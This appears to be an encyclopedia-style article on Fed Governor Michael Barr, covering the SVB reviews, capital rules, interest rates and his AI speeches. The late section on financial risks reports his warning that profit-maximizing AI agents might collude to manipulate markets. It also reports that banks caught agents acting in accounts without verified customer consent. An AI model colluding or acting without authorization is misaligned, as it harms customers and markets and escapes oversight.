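Davis Polk, a law firm that advises large banks, emphasized these differences in *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023). It argued that if the inspector general was right, tightening the rules for every bank above $100 billion would be a serious mistake. (The firm lists Margaret Tahyar, who wrote the textbook with Barr, as a contact.) Quarles said he had told supervisors at staff meetings to stop fussing over routine matters and concentrate on risks such as interest rates. The Federal Reserve has not released a record of the meetings, so nobody outside it can check this.

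The American Prospect (2026) defends Barr's report by arguing that the two reviews reached broadly similar conclusions. The reviews agreed about the bank and largely about the examiners, but much less about deregulation.

Bowman had wanted an outside review since 2023 and commissioned one after she succeeded Barr. She announced the first findings on September 18, 2026. The consulting firm Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known of the bank's weaknesses by March 2022. It attributed their delay to a "long-standing culture of risk aversion," in which examiners felt safer doing nothing than risking a mistake. It cleared the 2018 law and Quarles. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that Warren called the result "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history."

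Starling describes the examiners much as Barr did, since his reviewers had also found that they kept collecting evidence instead of acting. The disagreement is over where the habit came from. Bowman's point that Quarles left in October 2021 does not settle it, because the rules and expectations from his time stayed in place. Starling is not an ideal judge of the dispute, because Quarles has done work for the firm and by late September the Federal Reserve had not released its full report. Bowman also had a stake, because she had voted for the deregulation that Barr's report criticized, as senators on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) reminded her in a letter.

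### The Basel III endgame

Barr presented the results of his capital review on July 10, 2023. Capital requirements are a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which count risky holdings more heavily than safe ones. An ordinary business loan usually counts in full, while a US Treasury bond counts as zero. Large banks could use their own models to estimate some of their risks, and in 2017 an international committee of regulators agreed to restrict this. The "Basel III endgame" was the American version of that agreement. In *Holistic Capital Review* (2023), Barr argued for skepticism about how well bank managers or regulators could foresee new risks.

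The Federal Reserve and two other agencies published the proposal on July 27. It covered banks with at least $100 billion in assets and would have replaced many of their own risk estimates with standard formulas. These banks would also have had to count unrealized gains and losses on some of their bonds when calculating their capital, a requirement that had not applied to Silicon Valley Bank. The changes would have taken effect gradually between July 2025 and July 2028. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposed rules to strengthen capital requirements* (2023) estimates that the changes would raise required capital by 16 percent overall, and says most of the banks already had enough to comply.

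For example, a bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and a 10 percent capital requirement needs $100 billion of capital. A 16 percent increase would raise that to $116 billion. The requirement could stay at 10 percent, because the new formulas would treat the same assets as riskier and count them as $1,160 billion. The agencies expected the affected banks' risk-weighted assets to rise by 20 percent in total. Required capital would rise by less, because each bank has to meet several overlapping requirements and the strictest one determines how much it needs.

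The Board voted 4 to 2 to publish the proposal. Bowman and Christopher Waller, another Trump appointee, voted against it. Philip Jefferson voted in favor but said he would judge any final rule on its merits, according to American Banker's *Fed's Jefferson voices concerns over Basel III capital proposal*.

### Who would pay

*Statement by Governor Christopher J. Waller* (2023) compared higher capital requirements to a tax on banks' services. Banks could absorb the cost, pass it on to borrowers, or drop the services that require the most capital. Less regulated firms might take over any dropped services, out of regulators' sight.

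The cost to an average borrower need not be large. Suppose the bank in the example replaces $16 billion of debt with shareholders' money, and shareholders expect a return 6 percentage points higher than its lenders do. The bank then pays nearly $1 billion more a year, or about 10 cents for every $100 of risk-weighted assets. The figure could be lower, because a safer bank should be able to raise money more cheaply, or higher, because interest on debt is tax-deductible.

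But the increase would have been very uneven. Bowman (2023), in *Statement by Governor Michelle W. Bowman*, pointed out that risk-weighted assets from trading at the biggest banks would rise from $430 billion to $760 billion. She warned that cities might pay more to sell bonds and that companies might find it harder to protect themselves against currency swings. She also expected some of the smaller banks covered by the proposal to merge to afford the new requirements.

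Waller's best argument was about operational risk, which includes losses from lawsuits, fraud and failed systems. The proposal would have required capital for it on top of the capital for bad loans and trading losses. Waller argued that operational losses rarely happen at the same time as the others. Banks paid their largest fines over mortgages from the 2000s years after the financial crisis, once they had begun to recover. He compared the proposal to making a family keep one emergency fund for losing a job and another for a house fire. His argument is a good reason not to add the charges together in full, but it does not show that banks need no extra capital for operational risk. The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest banks, made much the same argument.

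Barr answered that the changes might affect some bank activities, but that the benefits of a system better able to withstand a crisis outweighed this. He put the increase for the largest banks at about $2 for every $100 of risk-weighted assets, according to Compliance Week's *Fed vice chair*. That would be $20 billion for the bank in the example. This is more than the average increase implies because the proposal raised requirements most for the biggest and most complex firms.

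Silicon Valley Bank's failure supported only part of his case. According to Starling, the bank's unrealized bond losses exceeded its capital, so a rule that counted them could have exposed its weakness much earlier. But most of the proposed increase would have fallen on giant banks with large trading and fee businesses, and Waller noted that depositors had moved money into those banks during the panic. To justify the increase for those banks, Barr had to rely on the general argument that nobody can predict where the next losses will come from.

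### The retreat

Banks fought the proposal with an advertising campaign and the usual comment letters. In January 2024, Waller called on the agencies to withdraw it and start again, as the ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported. He said operational risk accounted for more than half of the increase and that the calculation made "absolutely no sense." Powell announced in March that the agencies would revise the plan, and by July he supported publishing a new version for comment. House Republicans then demanded that the agencies withdraw the original proposal completely. Barr could not overrule the other governors, and Powell wanted broad agreement on the Board.

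On September 10, 2024, Barr said he would recommend a much weaker version of the plan. Required capital would rise by about 9 percent for the eight largest and most interconnected banks, instead of about 19 percent under the original plan. Banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets would escape most of the changes but would still have to count unrealized gains and losses on their bonds, the part of the plan that Silicon Valley Bank's failure had best supported. The agencies never formally proposed this version while Barr was Vice Chair.

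### Community lending and climate risk

In October 2023 the Federal Reserve and the other bank regulators adopted new rules under the Community Reinvestment Act, which Barr had defended as a scholar. Regulators would have judged large banks on their lending in places where they made many loans but had no branches. Such lending had become more important as banking moved online. Regulators would also have compared much of it with numerical benchmarks, a change for Barr, who had preferred a loose standard in 2005.

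Bank trade groups sued in Texas, arguing that the law covers only the communities where banks take deposits. A federal judge blocked the rules in March 2024, before the main requirements took effect. In July 2025, after Barr had stepped down as Vice Chair, the regulators proposed to repeal them and return to the 1995 version.

Barr's climate project was more modest. In 2023 the Federal Reserve asked the six largest US banks to estimate how some of their loans would perform after events such as a severe hurricane in the Northeast, or during a shift to a low-carbon economy. The results had no effect on the banks' capital requirements. The Federal Reserve published them in May 2024, and they mainly showed that many of the banks lacked good data on the buildings securing their loans and on how well those buildings were insured.

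### Stepping down as Vice Chair

During the 2024 presidential campaign, news reports suggested that Trump would try to fire or demote Barr if he won. Powell said after the election that a president had no legal power to do either. The Federal Reserve Act lets the president remove a governor only "for cause," but it does not specify whether the same protection covers the title of Vice Chair.

Supreme Court precedents supported both sides. In *Parsons v. United States* (1897), the court held that a four-year term did not stop the president from dismissing a federal prosecutor early. In *Wiener v. United States* (1958), however, it protected a member of a war claims commission, even though the statute did not mention removal, because the job required independence. No court had decided which approach applied to the Federal Reserve's vice chairs.

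On January 6, 2025, Barr announced that he would step down as Vice Chair on February 28, or sooner if the Senate confirmed a successor, and remain a governor. He had more than a year left in his term as Vice Chair. In a statement from the Federal Reserve (2025), he said that a fight over the post might be "a distraction from our mission." The Board said it would not take up any major new rules until he had a successor.

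Tim Scott, the Republican about to become chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said Barr had "failed to meet the responsibilities of his position" and called his proposed rules "disastrous." Fortune's *Top Fed regulator steps down after enraging JPMorgan Chase and Republicans* (2025) also explains that all seven seats on the Board were full, so by staying on as a governor, Barr left Trump to choose a sitting governor as the next vice chair or wait for a vacancy. Barr's decision preserved a vote for strict bank rules, but it also meant that the threat of removal had worked without anyone having to defend it in court.

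At a talk on generative AI in February, the moderator asked Barr who would succeed him. "It's anybody's guess," he replied, according to RISMedia. Trump chose Bowman, who took over in June 2025.

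## Governor since March 2025: bank rules, interest rates and artificial intelligence

As an ordinary governor, Barr could still vote on the Federal Reserve's bank rules but no longer led the writing of them. Bowman began loosening the rules within weeks of taking over, and Barr dissented repeatedly.

### Dissents on bank rules

The first dispute was over the supplementary leverage ratio, which requires a minimum amount of capital against everything a large bank holds, regardless of risk. Even Treasury bonds count in full. The eight largest banking groups had to meet a ratio of 5 percent at the parent company and 6 percent at their insured banks. On June 25, 2025, the Board proposed replacing both with 3 percent plus half of an existing surcharge that rises with a group's size and complexity. A group with a 2 percent surcharge would need 4 percent at both levels. If its insured bank had $1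 trillion of exposures, the bank's minimum capital would fall from $60 billion to $40 billion.

Bowman argued that regulators had meant the ratio as a backstop, but it had become the requirement limiting banks most. It discouraged them from trading Treasury bonds, which earn little but required as much capital as risky loans. That could leave too few buyers for the bonds in a panic. Barr doubted that banks would use the freed capital to trade Treasuries when other business paid better. He also warned that the change would make a large insured bank more likely to fail, at a cost to the deposit insurance fund. The board voted 5 to 2 for the change, with Adriana Kugler, another Biden appointee, joining Barr in dissent.

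The agencies estimated that required capital would fall by about $210 billion at the insured banks but only $13 billion at the parent companies, where other requirements still applied. Those requirements kept most of the money from going to shareholders, but a banking group could still move it from its insured bank to its other businesses. They therefore addressed the fear of large payouts better than they addressed Barr's concern about the insured banks. Regulators adopted a similar rule in November 2025.

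In July 2025 the Board proposed changing how it rates large banks. Each bank gets separate grades for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Previously, a failing grade in any area meant that a bank was not "well managed," which restricted its acquisitions and new activities. Under the new system, a bank with one failing grade can still count as well managed, provided the grade is the milder of the two failing grades. Bowman pointed out that about two-thirds of large institutions had recently been rated unsatisfactory, although most met expectations for capital and liquidity. Barr objected that banks with serious weaknesses could expand before fixing them. Silicon Valley Bank's history supports his objection, because its risk management was poor long before its reported capital looked low. The Board adopted the change in November.

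Barr also opposed changes to the annual stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates how much a large bank would lose in a severe recession and uses the estimate to set part of the bank's capital requirement. In October 2025 the Board proposed publishing its models and scenarios for comment before using them. Banking groups had already sued over the secrecy, and Bowman argued that banks and the public should be able to examine calculations that have legal force. Barr argued that banks would adjust their holdings to do well on a test they had already seen. Both arguments are sound, and the choice depends on whether fairness to the banks matters more than having a test they cannot prepare for.

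In March 2026 the regulators proposed a replacement for Barr's 2023 Basel III endgame plan. Unlike his plan, it would lower large banks' capital requirements somewhat. Bowman argued that excessive requirements had pushed ordinary lending, especially mortgages, out of banks. Barr opposed the new plan because it would leave banks with less capital to absorb losses.

### Interest rates under Warsh

At the start of 2026, Barr wanted to leave interest rates alone. Inflation was about 3 percent, a point above the Federal Reserve's target, and employers were neither hiring nor firing many people. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), a speech to business economists in New York on February 17, he said he would want evidence that goods prices were rising more slowly before he considered another cut. He told Brookings in *Brief remarks on the economic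 outlook and monetary policy* (2026) that he had supported the FOMC's March decision to hold rates steady.

Barr said on September 1 that tariffs, conflicts in the Middle East and the rapid AI build-out had knocked the economy off course, RISMedia reported. Two weeks later the FOMC voted unanimously to raise rates by a quarter point, to a range of 3.75 to 4 percent. On September 23 Barr said that "further policy adjustments" would probably be necessary to bring inflation down in good time. Saphir (2026), in *Fed's Barr says further rate hikes will likely be needed*, took this to mean at least two more increases, and contrasted Barr's remark with the refusal of Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor as chair, to give guidance about future rates.

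Barr and Warsh also differ on what AI means for interest rates. Warsh has argued that AI could make the economy efficient enough to grow faster without worsening inflation, which might allow lower rates. Barr agreed in February that higher productivity would let wages and output grow without adding to inflation. But he expected AI to raise the interest rate that keeps the economy in balance, because companies would borrow heavily to invest in AI and households that expected higher earnings would save less. He had already raised his own estimate of that rate modestly in 2025. If it rises from 3 to 3.5 percent, for example, a policy rate of 3.5 percent no longer restrains spending. In the short run, data centers could also drive up electricity prices. He concluded that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates."

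Events in 2026 have favored Barr's view of the short run. Inflation rose again in October, and many committee members blamed data center construction, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*. Warsh did not mention inflation when he opened an AI conference in San Francisco on November 16, but he warned that disappointing returns on AI could lower share prices and raise unemployment. Warsh's claim about productivity concerns a longer period, so a year of rising prices does not refute it.

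### Three scenarios for AI

Barr set out his approach to AI on February 18, 2025, ten days before he stepped down as Vice Chair. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a speech at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, he described two possible futures without predicting either. In one, people use generative AI to do their existing work faster. In the other, AI directs scientific research, and whole industries change. Barr saw a risk even in the milder future. If investors had paid for a transformation and got only ordinary gains in efficiency, share prices could fall as they did after the dot-com boom.

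In May 2025 he applied this approach to jobs at a conference in Reykjavik. His speech *AI and Central Banking* (2025), given that November at a financial technology festival in Singapore, covered central banks' own use of AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* (2025), he said on a panel there that he worried the United States would "let that pendulum swing too far" and lower its guardrails.

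In a February 2026 speech in New York, Barr revised the two scenarios and added a third. In the gradual adoption scenario, AI spreads somewhat faster than earlier technologies such as electricity, but firms need time to reorganize around it. Factories got the full benefit of electric power only after their owners had redesigned them, which took decades. Productivity may fall at first while a firm pays for new systems and training. The delay gives workers time to retrain and students time to choose different careers. Unemployment might rise a little, but real wages grow.

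Barr called the second scenario a "jobless boom." Earlier machines and software could automate only tasks that people could write down as explicit rules. AI learns from examples, so it can also take on work that experts do well but cannot fully explain. In this scenario, AI agents, which pursue goals with little supervision, replace many professional and service workers, while robots and driverless vehicles replace others. Start-ups built around AI drive out firms that cannot adapt. Output grows quickly, but much of the population cannot find work. Most of the gains go to the technology's owners unless governments redesign the social safety net.

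In the third scenario, progress stalls. Developers might run out of training data, electricity or capital, or businesses might lose interest when they see no quick improvement. Workers keep their jobs, but investors and lenders have already paid for the data centers. Barr compared this to the railroad bankruptcies that weakened banks before the Panic of 1893 and to the glut of fiber-optic cable in the early 2000s. He cited an estimate that AI investment would require $1 trillion of new debt in five years.

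He also noticed that some firms were spreading the cost of AI chips over five years or more, although three years had been usual for computer chips. A firm that spends $30 billion on chips and spreads the cost over five years reports $6 billion a year instead of $10 billion. This raises its reported profits at first, but if the chips are obsolete after three years, it still has $12 billion of cost to report.

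### The evidence in February 2026

Barr judged that the research so far was most consistent with gradual adoption of AI. In a December 2025 Census Bureau survey, 17 percent of businesses reported using AI, as did about 30 percent of those with more than 250 employees. The consulting firm McKinsey found 88 percent adoption among mostly large companies, but most were still experimenting. In a Federal Reserve project to update hundreds of databases, AI tools halved the time the work took and caught 30 percent more problems in testing.

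In discussing AI's effect on jobs, Barr relied partly on a study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They found that employment had fallen for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, relative to both other young workers and experienced workers in the same occupations. Total employment had not clearly changed. Another group of economists found that AI replaced workers at particular tasks, but firms moved those workers to other tasks and hired elsewhere. In a New York Fed survey, far more of the firms using AI planned to retrain staff than to lay them off.

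This evidence was little help in distinguishing gradual adoption from a jobless boom, because the two differ mainly in speed and even a rapid displacement of workers would begin with small effects on a few groups. Barr acknowledged that the findings did not rule out the more extreme scenarios. He therefore wanted society to prepare while adoption was still early, and noted that past efforts to help displaced workers had a discouraging record.

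### Who would gain

Barr discussed inequality in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), a speech at a Federal Reserve conference on July 14. The bottom half of American households own less than 3 percent of the country's wealth, while the top tenth own 59 percent. If AI mostly replaces workers, income will shift from workers to company owners, and that gap will widen.

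He worried most that a few AI developers might come to dominate the market. Drawing on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, he explained that developers with more data and computing power can build better models. AI also speeds up AI research, so the leaders can use their models to get further ahead. Smaller firms without access to the best models would then fall behind in productivity. But if the developers keep competing, AI could become cheap and widely available.

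The best evidence for a more equal outcome came from an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang. College-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first without AI and then with it. AI cut the average time by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent, and the people who had done worst without it improved most. But AI narrows gaps this way only among people who use it. In a Federal Reserve survey, 43 percent of workers with graduate degrees had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 percent of those with at most a high school degree.

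Barr also expected AI to create new kinds of work. As an example, he cited an estimate that 12 million Americans are full-time social media influencers. The example is weak, because the figure comes from a LinkedIn post and would mean that about one American worker in fourteen is a full-time influencer. His comparison with spreadsheets, which took over routine calculation and made accountants more productive, is more convincing.

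He said education, job training, competition and tax policy would help decide who gains, but he made no detailed proposals, saying those were for other policymakers. That limit is proper for a central banker, but it excludes most of the policies his scenarios call for. His broad advice on education was that judgment, curiosity and the liberal arts would probably matter as much as technical skill.

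### The scenarios after nine months

Barr's view of AI's effect on jobs changed little during 2026. In March he saw "a little bit" of an effect in some sectors' employment data, National Mortgage News' *Fed Gov. Barr says AI may cause 'dislocations' in labor force* reported. On September 29, he said in Detroit that AI had not yet materially affected the labor market but that governments and businesses should prepare, according to Campbell (2026), in *Barr*. At Yale on November 12 he again found "relatively little displacement," but saw signs that AI was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) describes the Yale speech as a call to prepare for "serious short-term disruptions," not a prediction of them. He also said that workers' bargaining power would affect how widely the benefits spread, according to IANS's *US* (2026).

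AI itself has changed much more. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting to expect rapid change. In *Import AI 477* (2026), which reprints the lecture, he writes that AI is starting to work at the frontier of science, sometimes on its own. Clark has a commercial interest in AI, but the advances are real and are strong evidence against the version of Barr's third scenario in which the technology stops improving. A financial bust is still possible, because AI can keep improving without earning enough to repay those who financed it.

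AI is now advancing at roughly the pace of the jobless boom scenario, while employment still looks like the gradual adoption scenario. Barr called the labor market solid in September. Either businesses need years to put AI's new abilities to use, as his first scenario assumes, or the job losses have yet to arrive.

Workers' share of national income is more worrying. Reuters reported that it fell to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, after staying between about 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century. The decline fits Barr's concern about owners gaining at workers' expense, but it began long before generative AI, so it cannot show how much AI has contributed.

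### Risks to the financial system

Four days after the Yale speech, Barr spoke in Milan about financial stability. He opened *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026) by noting that it was his fourth speech devoted entirely to AI in a year. The Federal Reserve had just published a survey in which 87 percent of its contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026).

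One danger he described was herding. Markets normally work because traders disagree, so sellers can find buyers. If many traders rely on a few AI models with overlapping training data, the models may react to news in the same way, and traders may all try to sell at once. A shared flaw, or false information planted by an attacker, could have the same effect. In February 2025 Barr had also warned that AI agents told to maximize profit might manipulate markets together. But he said in Milan that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

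He was also concerned about AI agents that manage people's bank accounts. An agent could move a customer's deposits at the first sign of trouble at a bank, leaving the bank and its regulators little time to respond. The run on Silicon Valley Bank was fast even though customers were deciding to move their money themselves. Deposit insurance gives small savers a reason to stay calm, but agents might move insured money too if another bank paid more interest. Since banks depend on customers who leave money in accounts that pay little, agents could make banks' funding more expensive even without a panic.

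This problem has already begun on a small scale. EconoTimes reports that large banks have caught agents trying to act in retail accounts when the banks could not verify that the customer had authorized them. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, Barr wanted banks to confirm a customer's consent to specific actions and to set technical limits on what agents can do (信報財經新聞, 2026).

In the speech, Barr cited a Federal Reserve estimate that AI companies had more than $3 trillion of obligations that do not appear on their balance sheets, including energy contracts, long leases on data centers and guarantees of resale values. That figure is the most they could owe rather than an estimate of their likely losses. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reports that the seven largest companies' recorded debt was on course to exceed $800 billion by the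 end of 2026.

The resale guarantees could spread losses. Suppose a start-up borrows $10 billion to buy chips, and a larger company guarantees that the lender can resell them for at least $7 billion. If the start-up defaults and the chips sell for only $4 billion, the larger company owes $3 billion. Defaults are most likely when demand for computing is weak, which is also when chip prices are lowest and the larger company's business is doing badly.

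Chip makers and large cloud companies have also invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and smaller cloud firms, which spend the money on their investors' chips and computing services. Barr said these firms will eventually need paying customers to replace this funding.

Even so, he was less worried about direct losses, because the large cloud companies had not yet borrowed or invested as much in total as telecommunications companies did in the broadband boom that began in 1995, and the biggest banks had plenty of capital. He was more concerned about hedge funds that had borrowed heavily, because a sharp fall in AI shares could force them to sell quickly and push prices down further. His confidence in the banks depends partly on capital requirements, which the Board has been lowering over his objections.
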